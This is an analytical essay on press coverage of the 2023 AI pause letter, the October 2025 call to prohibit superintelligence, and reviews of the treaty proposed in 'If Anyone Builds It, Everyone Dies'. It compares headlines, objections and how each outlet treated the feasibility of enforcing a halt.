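Reuters' first report, which the Utah broadcaster KSL ran as *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'*, gave the length of the pause and mentioned the audited safety protocols. It left out the demand that governments impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act. The last person quoted, the AI researcher Johanna Björklund, saw no need for a pause and wanted stricter transparency requirements for researchers instead. Kelly's (2023) report for CNN, *Elon Musk and other tech leaders call for pause*, included the government moratorium but quoted no critics and did not discuss how a pause would work.

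In an Associated Press report, published by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Elon Musk and prominent computer scientists call for a halt* (2023), the law professor James Grimmelmann called a pause a good idea but said the letter was vague and "doesn't take the regulatory problems seriously". The report did not explain what those problems were or whether the organisers had an answer.

BBC News' *Elon Musk among experts urging a halt to AI training* quoted an earlier OpenAI blog post about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. The company, which had developed the most powerful model at the time, had written that AGI developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at decisive moments. The article did not explore what such coordination would involve. The BBC asked OpenAI whether it backed the letter, but the company had not commented.

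The most hopeful report was in *TIME*. *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (Perrigo, 2023) quoted only supporters and closed with the signatories' claim that society had paused other dangerous technologies before and could do so again. Ending on a precedent is a sign that a story treats coordination as achievable. But the article did not name any of the earlier technologies or describe a way to check that laboratories had stopped, and those omissions matter more than the ending.

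*Wired*'s reporters were the only ones to judge the proposal's feasibility in their own words. *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* pointed out that the signatories wanted a verifiable halt but didn't suggest how to verify it, and that a government moratorium seemed unlikely within six months. Nobody in the article answered either point, so the article counts as naive. The label isn't a criticism of the reporters, who were right that the letter contained no method of verification.

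OpenAI also told *Wired* that it was not training GPT-5, which was close to what the signatories asked for, at least for the time being. The article moved on to GPT-4's abilities without addressing an obvious next question, whether OpenAI would promise not to start if its competitors promised the same.

In The New York Times' *Elon Musk and Others Call for Pause on A.I* (2023), Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and entrepreneur who had signed the letter, acknowledged that it might be hard to persuade companies and other researchers to accept a moratorium. The newspaper added his comments about an hour after first publishing the story. The revised version counts as naive under the rule for stories that call coordination difficult, because nobody explained how to overcome the difficulty. That is harsh, since the doubt takes up one sentence and the report ends with Marcus calling the letter's spirit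 "exactly right". Another coder could reasonably choose *remedy not assessed*.

### Elon Musk in the headlines

AllSides, an American website that compares coverage from the political left, centre and right, observed in *Tech Experts, Including Elon Musk, Call for Pause on AI Development* that almost every headline featured Musk's name. The observation mostly holds up. All seven of the stories described so far, except *Wired*'s, have a headline that names him. So do three of four other early reports:

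- Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, for *Fortune*
- Axios' *Key lines from Elon Musk, others' call to pause AI development* (2023)
- Bloomberg's *Pause AI systems, they are a risk to society*, under a headline in the Indian newspaper *Business Standard* that goes on to name "Elon Musk, experts"

The exception is DW's *Tech experts call for 6-month pause on AI development* (2023). The count is therefore nine headlines out of eleven. *TIME* last updated its page in November 2025, so its headline may have changed since 2023. Without it, the count is eight out of ten. Of the three headlines AllSides itself featured, two named Musk and the third was *Wired*'s.

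Editors had an ordinary reason to emphasise Musk, since he was far better known than anyone else on the list. He also had connections to the organisers. The BBC described him as an external adviser to the Future of Life Institute. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, his foundation gave the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor. Reuters later corrected a story that had called the foundation the institute's primary donor to say "a major donor".

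Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said Musk had no part in drafting the letter. Readers who thought the pause was Musk's idea would naturally judge it by their opinion of him, which has little to do with whether laboratories could check on one another. The association between Musk and the pause also lasted. In Columbia Journalism Review's *How the media is covering ChatGPT*, Tow Center researchers found that Fox News often mentioned Musk in its ChatGPT coverage, and they listed his call for a six-month halt among his statements.

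Reporters also examined whether the signatures were real. CNN corrected a report that Bill Gates and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed. Perrigo noticed Altman's name appear and then disappear, and warned that *TIME* could not verify every signature. PC Gamer listed fake signatures, including that of China's president, Xi Jinping.

### Hype, motives and enforcement

Critics made three objections to the letter. Some thought it exaggerated AI's future dangers and distracted people from present harms. Others thought the signatories wanted a commercial advantage. The third objection was that nobody could enforce a pause, or that a pause would help China. Only the third is about feasibility, and it came up less often than the first.

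The letter's best-known critics were Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models that the letter cited. In a reply published by the DAIR Institute (2023) on 31 March, they accused the signatories of "fearmongering and AI hype". They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" drew attention away from the exploitation of workers, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wanted laws requiring companies to document their training data and take responsibility for what their systems produce.

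Reuters covered this objection in a separate story the same day, *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring "active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher whose work the letter cited, said that AI could worsen risks such as nuclear war without reaching human-level intelligence. Tegmark replied that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously, and that citing researchers meant only that their work supported a particular sentence. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who was also cited, defended the letter.

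Although the Stochastic Parrots authors opposed the letter, they wrote that the AI race was "not a preordained path" but a set of decisions that companies made for profit, and that regulation should shape those decisions. They disagreed with the letter about which dangers regulators should deal with first. Fox Business put their charge of fearmongering in the headline of *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. A story that reported only that charge could easily lead readers to think the authors rejected any attempt to restrain the companies.

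They also complained about the "positive media coverage" the letter had received. The description fits *TIME*'s and CNN's reports, which quoted no critics, but five of the eight stories mentioned hype or present harms. Some stories quoted critics directly. The BBC, for example, quoted Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, who objected to a focus on "speculative, futuristic risk".

The blog post *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* makes the clearest case that some signatories may have had commercial motives. Since GPT-4 was thought to be the most powerful model, a ban on anything stronger would hold back OpenAI while its competitors improved their own systems. Some signatories worked for those competitors. Emad Mostaque, for instance, ran Stability AI, whose image generator competed with OpenAI's. Musk's later conduct made the suspicion more plausible. The Los Angeles Times'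 *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) said that after the letter came out, he was reported to be backing a ChatGPT competitor called TruthGPT.

Tegmark found it "quite hilarious" that people thought Musk was trying to slow down the competition, and said the campaign was "not about one company". Whatever the signatories' motives were, if a pause would erase the leading company's advantage, that company has a reason to refuse and its rivals have a reason to sign. Negotiators would have to offer the leader something or compel it to take part. Critics treated the rivals' incentive as evidence of bad faith, so readers learned very little about how such a bargain might work.

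Grimmelmann and Dori-Hacohen accused Musk of hypocrisy for other reasons. Grimmelmann cited Tesla's resistance to accountability for its self-driving software, and Dori-Hacohen cited reports that misinformation increased on Twitter after Musk bought it. Neither criticism affects the case for a pause.

**Enforcement and China.** Four of the eight stories mentioned feasibility, most in only a sentence or so. Besides the remarks by *Wired*, Marcus and Grimmelmann, Mitchell told Reuters it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, which matters because inspectors cannot enforce a limit without a clear definition. The Future of Life Institute suggested its computing threshold the same day, but Tegmark's answers in the story concern the other objections.

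None of the eight reporters quoted anyone arguing that a pause would help China. Kelly mentioned the Chinese companies Baidu and Tencent as developers of similar technology but did not say they would catch up. The argument must have been circulating, because the institute had published a reply to it by 31 March.

| Story | Hype or present harms | Motives | Feasibility | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
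| Reuters, 29 March (KSL) | Björklund | Not raised | Not raised | Remedy not assessed |
| CNN (Kelly) | Not raised | Not raised | Not raised | Remedy not assessed |
| AP (The Philadelphia Inquirer) | AP asks "Is this AI hysteria?" | Grimmelmann, on Musk | Grimmelmann: vague on regulation | Remedy not assessed |
| BBC News | Narayanan | Not raised | Only OpenAI's earlier remark in favour of coordination | Remedy not assessed |
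| TIME (Perrigo) | Not raised | Not raised | Only unnamed precedents | Remedy not assessed |
| Wired | Unnamed people in technology | Not raised | No means of verification; moratorium unlikely within six months | Naive |
| The New York Times | Not raised as an objection | Not raised | Marcus: others may be hard to persuade | Naive, narrowly |
| Reuters, 31 March | Mitchell, Dori-Hacohen and others | Mitchell, Dori-Hacohen; Tegmark replies | Mitchell: unclear threshold | Remedy not assessed |

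The most common objection to the letter was hype, and this objection received a second wave of coverage. The British trade publication Computing combined it with the question of motives in *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash*, where critics said the letter favoured the companies already pushing the technology. People who followed the argument for a week would have heard much more about whether the signatories were worried about the right things than about whether the laboratories could stop.

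### The TIME essay and the White House briefing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, did not sign the letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. He explained this in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (Yudkowsky, 2023), an opinion essay that *TIME* published on 29 March, but wrote that a six-month moratorium was better than none.

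*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs. He wanted nuclear-armed allies to be willing to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent such runs. He wrote that people hearing about this for the first time deserved an honest account of what a shutdown would take. He thought it could happen only if policymakers realised that their own children would otherwise die.

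At a White House briefing that week, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about Yudkowsky's warning. According to Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling*, he said that an expert expected "literally everyone on Earth" to die without an indefinite pause, and the room laughed. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* reported that he then asked whether she agreed that this did "not sound good". Jean-Pierre laughed and told him his delivery was "quite something".

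Coverage focused on Jean-Pierre's laughter. *The Independent* reported the exchange under a headline that began with it, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means* (Asher, 2023), and Mediaite's headline went on to mention a "Robot Apocalypse". In Hallin's terms, Yudkowsky's claim fell in the sphere of deviance, where people do not feel obliged to answer an idea. That may read too much into the exchange, since Jean-Pierre was commenting on Doocy's manner and nobody gave a reason why a worldwide moratorium would fail.

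Some outlets did report what Yudkowsky proposed. Fox News explained in its report that he wanted a moratorium that was "indefinite and worldwide", and the Latin Times reported that he was proposing international cooperation to shut down the development of powerful systems. But a reader who saw only the headlines about the briefing would have learned that an expert expected everyone to die and that the White House had laughed, without learning what governments might do about the danger.

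### Why people signed

Reporters often treated the signatories as a group who feared extinction and expected a pause. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 early signatories, received contributions from 37 and interviewed 21. Hardly any of those who responded had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe.

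Some disagreed with much of what they had signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. They signed anyway because they thought AI development was moving too fast and wanted to say so publicly. What they hoped to achieve depended on the audience:

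- **Developers.** Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious.
- **Regulators.** Alan Winfield signed to draw attention to AI's risks, and said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would.
- **The public.** Several wanted people to notice risks such as misinformation, lost jobs and the power of a few companies.

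These answers show that many signatories shared the critics' concerns about present-day AI, which complicates the complaint that the letter was all about science fiction. Some early reports had already made this clear. Peter Stone, a signatory at the University of Texas at Austin, told *Wired* that he was not personally worried about existential dangers and wanted time to learn how people used and misused existing models. Will Knight later covered the students' findings for *Wired*, in an article that MIT News summarised, and wrote that relatively few signatories saw AI as a looming threat to humanity "despite the letter's public reception".

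Many of the signatories interviewed used the demand for a pause, which was unlikely to be met, to pursue more likely results such as regulation, caution and public debate. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, did not believe that anyone who signed "would actually expect a six-month pause".

The evidence is limited. Struckman and Kupiec wrote the paper for a university course, without peer review, and they acknowledge its sampling bias. About a quarter of the people they emailed replied, and those people may have had more complicated views than the ones who did not. Most of the dated interviews took place in April and May 2023, when the laboratories had shown no sign of pausing, so some signatories may have remembered their hopes as lower than they were. But Marcus told *The New York Times* about the difficulty on the day the letter came out, which suggests that hindsight does not explain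 all of the pessimism.

In an interview, Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, explained the main obstacle to a pause better than most reporters did. He said that the companies were not trying to destroy the world, and he thought a pause was improbable partly because they did not trust one another to stop too. He, or any specialist in arms control, could have led reporters to ask what would give the companies that trust.

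### How journalists looked back on the letter

Two months later, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a 22-word statement from the Center for AI Safety about the risk of extinction from AI. Journalists covering the statement mentioned the pause letter mostly to note who had not signed it. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* noted that the letter had few signatures from the leading laboratories. The Los Angeles Times wrote that executives of the major AI companies had not supported the letter, and that its signatories had gone "significantly further" than the new statement by asking for a pause.

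The comparison shows that it is easier to agree on a danger than on a remedy. According to *The New York Times*, the organisers kept the May statement short to unite experts who disagreed about specific risks and how to prevent them. The executives supported the statement, which did not call for them to stop anything.

In September, six months after the letter, the Guardian (2023) reported that it had "failed to secure a hiatus" despite more than 30,000 signatures. Asked why, Tegmark said that technology executives were locked in a "race to the bottom". He also said that he had not expected the letter to stop companies from working on models more powerful than GPT-4. He had an obvious reason to say this, because he had organised a campaign that missed its stated goal, but it agrees with what many signatories told Struckman and Kupiec.

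"Race to the bottom" could mean that competition will defeat any attempt to stop, or that it defeats only voluntary attempts, so governments have to impose a common limit. Tegmark's explanation fits the second reading better, because a company in such a race may want to stop but be unable to do so alone. Since no government imposed the moratorium that the signatories had wanted as a fallback, the outcome shows that an open letter could not stop the race but leaves open whether an enforced agreement could.

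The letter's effect on debate is easier to see than its effect on AI companies. Perilli said it brought media coverage and increased attention from regulators that nothing else could have produced. Within days, a reporter had asked the White House about an indefinite pause. Reiner believed the letter had also slowed the companies down, but admitted it was "impossible to know" whether they would otherwise have gone faster.

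## How was the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence reported?

Two and a half years after its pause letter, the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement with a much more varied list of signatories. The statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Most reporters described this accurately, but they wrote far more about who had signed than about how anyone could stop development.

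The counts below come from nine news reports published at the launch: three by news agencies, one from Thailand and five by business or specialist outlets. The reports are not a random sample. Outlets that ran the same agency text count as one report, except in the comparison of headlines, because editors usually write their own. None of the nine reporters described a way to enforce the prohibition. Eight of the reports count as *remedy not assessed* and one, narrowly, as *gesture*.

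### Who was in the headlines

Editors gave different headlines to the report by the French news agency AFP, *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). *The Jakarta Post* dropped the celebrities and ran it as *AI experts, politicians urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). Turkey's Daily Sabah used *Prince Harry, Meghan join hundreds urging AI superintelligence ban*. Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK, chose the mildest wording, *Over 700 leaders urge caution in super AI race* (2025), which didn't mention that the signatories wanted a ban.

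The Associated Press text also had several headlines. The agency itself used *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* (2025). *Fortune* published the same text as O'Brien (2025), under a headline that begins *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* and ends "before it destroys the world". CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now* had a calmer headline. Its editors also softened the first sentence, changing O'Brien's description of superintelligence from "that threatens humanity" to "they say could threaten humanity".

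Ten more headlines lead with the people who signed:

- Royals and other celebrities: Bloomberg, whose story also ran in *China Daily*'s Asia edition under almost the same headline (counted once here); Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI*, for *Fortune*; Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban on AI*; and Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*
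- The political right: Dastin (2025), in *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban*, for Reuters; and, in South Korea, Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*
- People in technology: The Nation (Thailand)'s *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025); CNBC's *Wozniak, Branson, and Hundreds Urge Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'*; 9to5Mac's *Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak supports an interim ban on AI superintelligence*; and The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*

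That makes 17 headlines out of 20. Of the other three, The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* begins with the organisers. Only two begin with the appeal: CyberScoop's *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI, highlighting growing mainstream concern* and Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025).

In 2023, nine of 11 headlines named Elon Musk. In 2025, the most common names, Prince Harry and Meghan, appeared in only seven of the 20, so readers were less likely to see the ban as one man's project. Most of the 2025 headlines mentioned a ban or a halt, but only two suggested that it could be lifted, using the words "for now" and "interim".

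The coalition's membership matters because only governments can impose a prohibition, and Scher and colleagues at MIRI thought their own treaty lacked political will. The support of Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's adviser, is some evidence about political will in Washington. Dastin wrote that it reflected "potentially growing AI unease among the populist right" while people with ties to Silicon Valley held influential posts in the administration. O'Brien described Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck as part of the organisers' attempt to appeal to Trump's movement. Transformer pointed to Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who was an early Trump supporter. But none of these reporters asked anyone whether such allies could change the government's policy.

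### How many people signed

The reported number of signatories depended on when the reporter checked. AFP and CyberScoop gave more than 700, The Nation (Thailand) more than 800, and CNBC more than 850. Nolan reported more than 1,000 in an article timestamped about two and a half hours after RTHK's copy of the AFP text.

By that evening the institute was claiming over 15,000 signatures. The conservative group Turning Point USA reported more than 29,000, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* more than 50,000. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the call, titled its newsletter from about the end of October *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, but the text gives the figure as "almost 65,000".

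These figures probably measure different things. The first several hundred signatories were mostly people the institute had recruited before the launch, whereas the later thousands included any member of the public who signed on the website. A large total is a sign of public interest, but it doesn't show how many experts agreed.

### What readers learned about the ban

Eight of the nine reporters said that the ban had conditions. Five quoted both conditions, and The Nation (Thailand) paraphrased them fairly. Dastin wrote that the ban would last "until the public demands it", which is a stricter condition than public support. Semafor's three-paragraph item left the conditions out.

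AFP quoted a sentence as coming from the open letter, but it matches the summary in Hardin's launch release. In that sentence, the prohibition would last until the technology is "reliably safe and controllable, and has public buy-in". It omits the letter's requirement for scientific consensus, which was the only indication of who would judge whether superintelligence was safe. At least four outlets repeated the mistake by publishing the AFP text.

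The statement does not specify who should act, so reporters supplied their own answers. Nolan wrote that it called on the leading AI laboratories to halt. O'Brien described it as "squarely aimed at tech giants". Both are reasonable guesses about whose work would stop, but they make a prohibition sound like a request for companies to stop voluntarily, which is much easier to dismiss.

The scope of the ban could also be hard to follow. O'Brien first described superintelligence as AI designed to "surpass humans at many tasks". Existing systems already did that, so a reader could think the signatories wanted to ban them too. He quoted the statement's much higher threshold a few paragraphs later. O'Brien and The Decoder both reported a call for a ban, but also quoted Stuart Russell's remark that the proposal was not a ban "in the usual sense". The two descriptions are compatible if Russell meant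 that developers could proceed once they had shown their work was safe, but neither article explained this.

No reporter explained how anyone would detect a forbidden project, and none reported asking a government or an AI company whether it would comply. Reuters sought comment from Bannon and Beck. In the Associated Press report, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said he had written to the heads of the major American AI developers but had not expected them to sign.

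| Report | Signatories | Conditions for lifting the ban | What it included about feasibility | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press (O'Brien) | No total | Both | 2023 letter ignored; Tegmark wants the US government to step in | Remedy not assessed, close to achievable |
| Reuters (Dastin) | No total | Both, paraphrased | Industry and US government have opposed such pauses | Remedy not assessed |
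| AFP | Over 700 | Safety and public buy-in, without scientific consensus | A separate call for an international agreement | Remedy not assessed |
| *Fortune* (Nolan) | Over 1,000 | Both | Nothing | Remedy not assessed |
| The Nation (Thailand) | Over 800 | Both, paraphrased | Nothing | Remedy not assessed |
| CyberScoop | Over 700 | Both | 2023 letter ignored; unclear whether governments or companies will act | Remedy not assessed |
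| The Decoder | Over 1,000 | Both | 2023 letter had no effect on the industry's pace | Gesture, narrowly |
| Transformer | No total | Both | White House dismissive; companies still racing | Remedy not assessed |
| Semafor | "Hundreds" | Neither | 2023 letter ignored | Remedy not assessed |

The Associated Press report came closest to presenting coordination as achievable. Tegmark said that AI executives were "stuck in this race to the bottom" and felt an irresistible pressure not to be overtaken. He proposed stigmatising the race until "the U.S. government just steps in". This identifies the main obstacle for American companies and a way round it, since a common rule would bind them all. But he did not explain what the government would do, and O'Brien had already reported that Trump's staff were trying to reduce limits on AI. The report does not mention foreign developers. Another coder could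 still choose *achievable*, because the report ends with Tegmark.

Only The Decoder shows several signs of treating the statement as a gesture. Its headline presents the statement as "another warning" from a familiar group, and the article points out that the last warning changed nothing and reports that some people consider such warnings exaggerated or "strategic". The label only narrowly fits, because nobody in the article calls the statement symbolic.

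Only AFP connected the statement to an international agreement. Its report ended by mentioning a call, made a month earlier during the United Nations General Assembly, for governments to agree on "red lines for AI" by the end of 2026. The reporter could naturally have gone on to ask how such an agreement might work, but did not.

### From "hype" to "fear-mongering"

Four of the nine reports in 2025 mentioned the view that fears about AI were exaggerated. Hype was also the most common objection to the 2023 letter, appearing in five of eight reports along with present-day harms. The best-known critics in 2023 were researchers who wanted stricter rules on existing AI, but in 2025 much of the objection came from officials and companies that opposed new limits.

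Dastin wrote that "many in the technology industry and the U.S. government" thought the worries were unwarranted and bad for innovation. Transformer, which disclosed that the Future of Life Institute funds its publisher, reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had dismissed talk of existential risk. It also reported that David Sacks, who oversaw AI policy, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" a week before the launch.

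None of the nine reporters quoted a critic who said the statement distracted people from present-day harms. Critics had made that complaint against the pause, but in the Associated Press report a signatory, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, cited present-day harms as a reason to support a ban. He wanted AI that could help cure diseases, but not AI that would "groom our kids" or "turn us all into slop junkies".

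Four of the nine reporters also raised a new objection, that AI companies had ignored the first letter. They were right, but none of them pointed out that the 2023 letter was an appeal to companies, while the new statement called for a prohibition. None of the nine mentioned China, although fear of losing to China was the main argument against the ban in opinion articles.

### "If it is outlawed, only outlaws will have it"

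Three days after the launch, Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) called the statement "profoundly naive". The writer argued that companies, investors and armed forces had too much at stake for a petition to stop them. The writer also predicted that if the West did impose a ban, China would speed up and gain a monopoly, while criminals and rogue states would work in secret. In the writer's view, the only protection against a hostile superintelligence was a friendly one.

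The China argument depends on the West stopping while China carries on. The statement does not limit the prohibition to the West, but it gives no reason to think China would join, so the objection exposes a real gap. It counts against a one-sided ban but doesn't settle whether both sides could agree to a ban and check on each other. The article's author would oppose even that agreement, however good the inspections, because of a belief that creating superintelligent "mind children" is humanity's cosmic destiny.

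Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* summarised a similar article, which called a ban "unilateral disarmament". It added that nobody could enforce one, because superintelligence is a form of knowledge and governments cannot outlaw mathematics. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues partly avoids this problem by tracking chips, which inspectors can count. The argument is stronger against the treaty's limits on research, which target knowledge.

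In December, Daniel Castro made a more moderate criticism in *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (Castro, 2025). He argued that a ban rested on speculation and would weaken American security, and he preferred incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems. Those measures might catch problems in existing models, but they would help against superintelligence only if the first serious incident left time to respond, and the signatories doubt that it would.

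The most careful critic was Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, collected his exchange with the statement's supporters. Ball argued that the statement was easy to sign only because it had no details, and that any real policy "would not feel nice to sign". He said that without worldwide coordination, somebody would build superintelligence as soon as it became possible. Preventing that would take a global body with almost unchecked power, which he thought would be worse.

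Ball objected most to the conditions. He said he would have kept quiet about a permanent ban, but did not see how research could continue in practice under a rule of "until proven safe". This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the call, because he assumed the organisers had added the conditions to win over people like Ball.

Tegmark replied that people can call for a rule before they know how to implement it. He said campaigners against child labour did not first have to define "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour were far easier to put into practice. Tegmark is right about the order in which reforms happen, but his comparison leaves out the hardest part of banning superintelligence, which is stopping other countries from building it. A country can protect its own children by banning child labour whatever its neighbours do, but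 if superintelligence is as dangerous as the signatories believe, a ban in one country protects nobody once another country builds it.

Others questioned whether enforcement required unchecked power, and one respondent pointed out that governments already ban unsafe technologies without it. The American and Chinese vetoes in the MIRI treaty provide some check on its governing body, but little reassurance for countries without a veto.

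Tristan Harris, a technology ethicist who signed, answered the China objection. He wrote that neither side would win by building something it could not control. He cited the agreement between Xi Jinping and Joe Biden on AI and nuclear weapons, which The Korea Times later cited too. Harris described it as keeping AI out of nuclear command systems altogether, but the two leaders promised only not to delegate nuclear decisions to AI. The precedent is still relevant, though that promise required each country to give up far less than a ban on superintelligence would. None of the nine news reports included the objection or his reply.

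### Did the missing plan help win the signatures?

Ball and the statement's supporters agreed that it was not a policy. Kokotajlo wrote that it was "not an actual detailed policy proposal" and that much work remained. thezvi, who also signed, described it as a way to create common knowledge, after which people could work out specific plans. The statement was therefore partly an intentional gesture, though the signatories hoped it would lead to something more.

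Leaving out the details probably helped to attract such a mixed group. Nate Soares, who had just co-written a book that came with a proposed treaty, would have worded the statement differently but supported it rather than argue over small differences. Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, would probably not both have signed a text that gave an international agency power over American data centres. Brevity can't be the whole explanation, because the much longer 2023 letter also gathered more than 30,000 signatures, and the institute had deliberately sought out conservatives for the new statement.

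A specific demand also has drawbacks. thezvi complained that opponents had spent years using the 2023 letter as "a club" against anyone worried about advanced AI, including people who had never wanted a pause. A vaguer statement is harder to attack, but it also gives reporters less to investigate. The October 2025 statement didn't specify inspectors, thresholds or penalties, so reporters described the signatories, though a few calls to arms-control specialists could have filled the gap. Ball and Tegmark later debated the matter at length on Shapira's podcast, in *Max Tegmark vs Dean Ball*, long after the news reports had appeared.

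Coverage of the names did serve the statement's stated aim, since a headline with Prince Harry, Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton shows readers that very different people oppose a rush to superintelligence. But in a race, the competitors' opinions matter most. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter lists researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the signatories, as well as Andrew Yao, one of China's most eminent computer scientists. Their support is more relevant than Prince Harry's to whether rivals might be willing to stop together. None of the nine reports mentioned these signatories, though some may have signed after the launch.

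## What did reviewers of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" make of its treaty?

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published a month before the October 2025 statement, came with a draft treaty for a worldwide ban. The statement gave reporters no such plan to examine. Reviewers of the book also had more space than news reporters and could give their own opinions, so they were better placed to say whether such a ban could work.

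Five of the ten pieces counted here said, more or less, that the treaty could not be achieved, and they count as *naive*, two of them only narrowly. Three more mention at least part of the book's remedy but count as *remedy not assessed*, and the other two don't mention it. None presents the treaty as achievable or as a gesture. The ten pieces are nine reviews and one profile, and are not a random sample.

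### The limit on chips

Yudkowsky and Soares propose that nobody should own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Three reviewers gave the figure, all correctly. Transformer's *Book Review* said that an international authority would monitor any larger cluster. *More Was Possible*, Collier's review for the magazine *Asterisk*, added that companies train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Chilson's (2026) review for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, described a ban on owning more than eight "without oversight". That qualifier is important because a university could keep a larger cluster if it accepted monitoring.

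None of the three explained how much computing power eight chips provide. They all used the term "GPU", which many people know from gaming computers, so the limit could sound like a rule for hobbyists. Yudkowsky and Soares had in mind chips such as Nvidia's H100. Nine H100s cost at least $270,000, according to *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips* on the book's website. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so eight would match roughly 24 to 80 home computers. The treaty text now sets the threshold at 16.

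"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" admits that a low limit would hamper a few people's projects, but argues that a limit set too high "means everyone dies". That argument will persuade only someone who already accepts the danger. It also leaves out the larger cost to companies and investors that expect to profit from more capable models. Collier wrote that mainstream AI safety organisations think the book's policies would "tank the global economy", though she gave no estimate of the damage.

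The treaty would also ban some AI research, but Chilson overstated the ban when he wrote that "all AI research must stop immediately". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review for the legal and security website *Lawfare*, quotes a passage that covers only research and development "that could result in superintelligence". The difference may be small in practice, since much ordinary research makes AI more capable. Chilson also objected that the ban would hit a technology "already delivering" benefits in health and productivity. However, people could keep using existing models under the treaty, though they would lose the benefits of future ones.

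### Force against data centres

Five of the ten pieces mention military attacks. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, another page on the book's website, says that force "may be required" if a country is determined to build superintelligence despite international pressure, and that governments should make this clear in advance so that nobody miscalculates. It argues that saving humanity would justify limited strikes, and even a war if the other country chose to escalate. Under the draft treaty, countries would use force only after penalties such as sanctions.

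The most accurate description is in Kevin Roose's profile of Yudkowsky for *The New York Times*, which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted as *DoomsdAI*. Roose rejected the idea of bombing data centres but told readers that it was meant for "rogue nations" developing superhuman AI in violation of international agreements.

Chilson quoted the book's list of "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes" and correctly reported that the authors would risk nuclear war. He left out the penalties that come before these. He also wrote that "militarized international bodies" would enforce the ban, but the draft treaty leaves military action to member states.

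*The end is nigh*, Ball's (2025) review in *The Spectator*, went much further. He wrote that nuclear powers would track all AI research and "strike militarily any country engaging in such practices". He did not mention a treaty, inspections or any step before an attack. He also mocked the authors for assuming that the superpowers would trust one another, but the authors insist on monitoring because they assume the superpowers would not.

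Ball made a better point when he asked whether China would accept an American attack on North Korea over AI research. The authors' coalition includes China, but a member could still think a particular attack was unjustified. The authors cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the strike is little guide to what would happen if the offender were a nuclear power, which is the case where Ball's warning of "global thermonuclear war" is most plausible.

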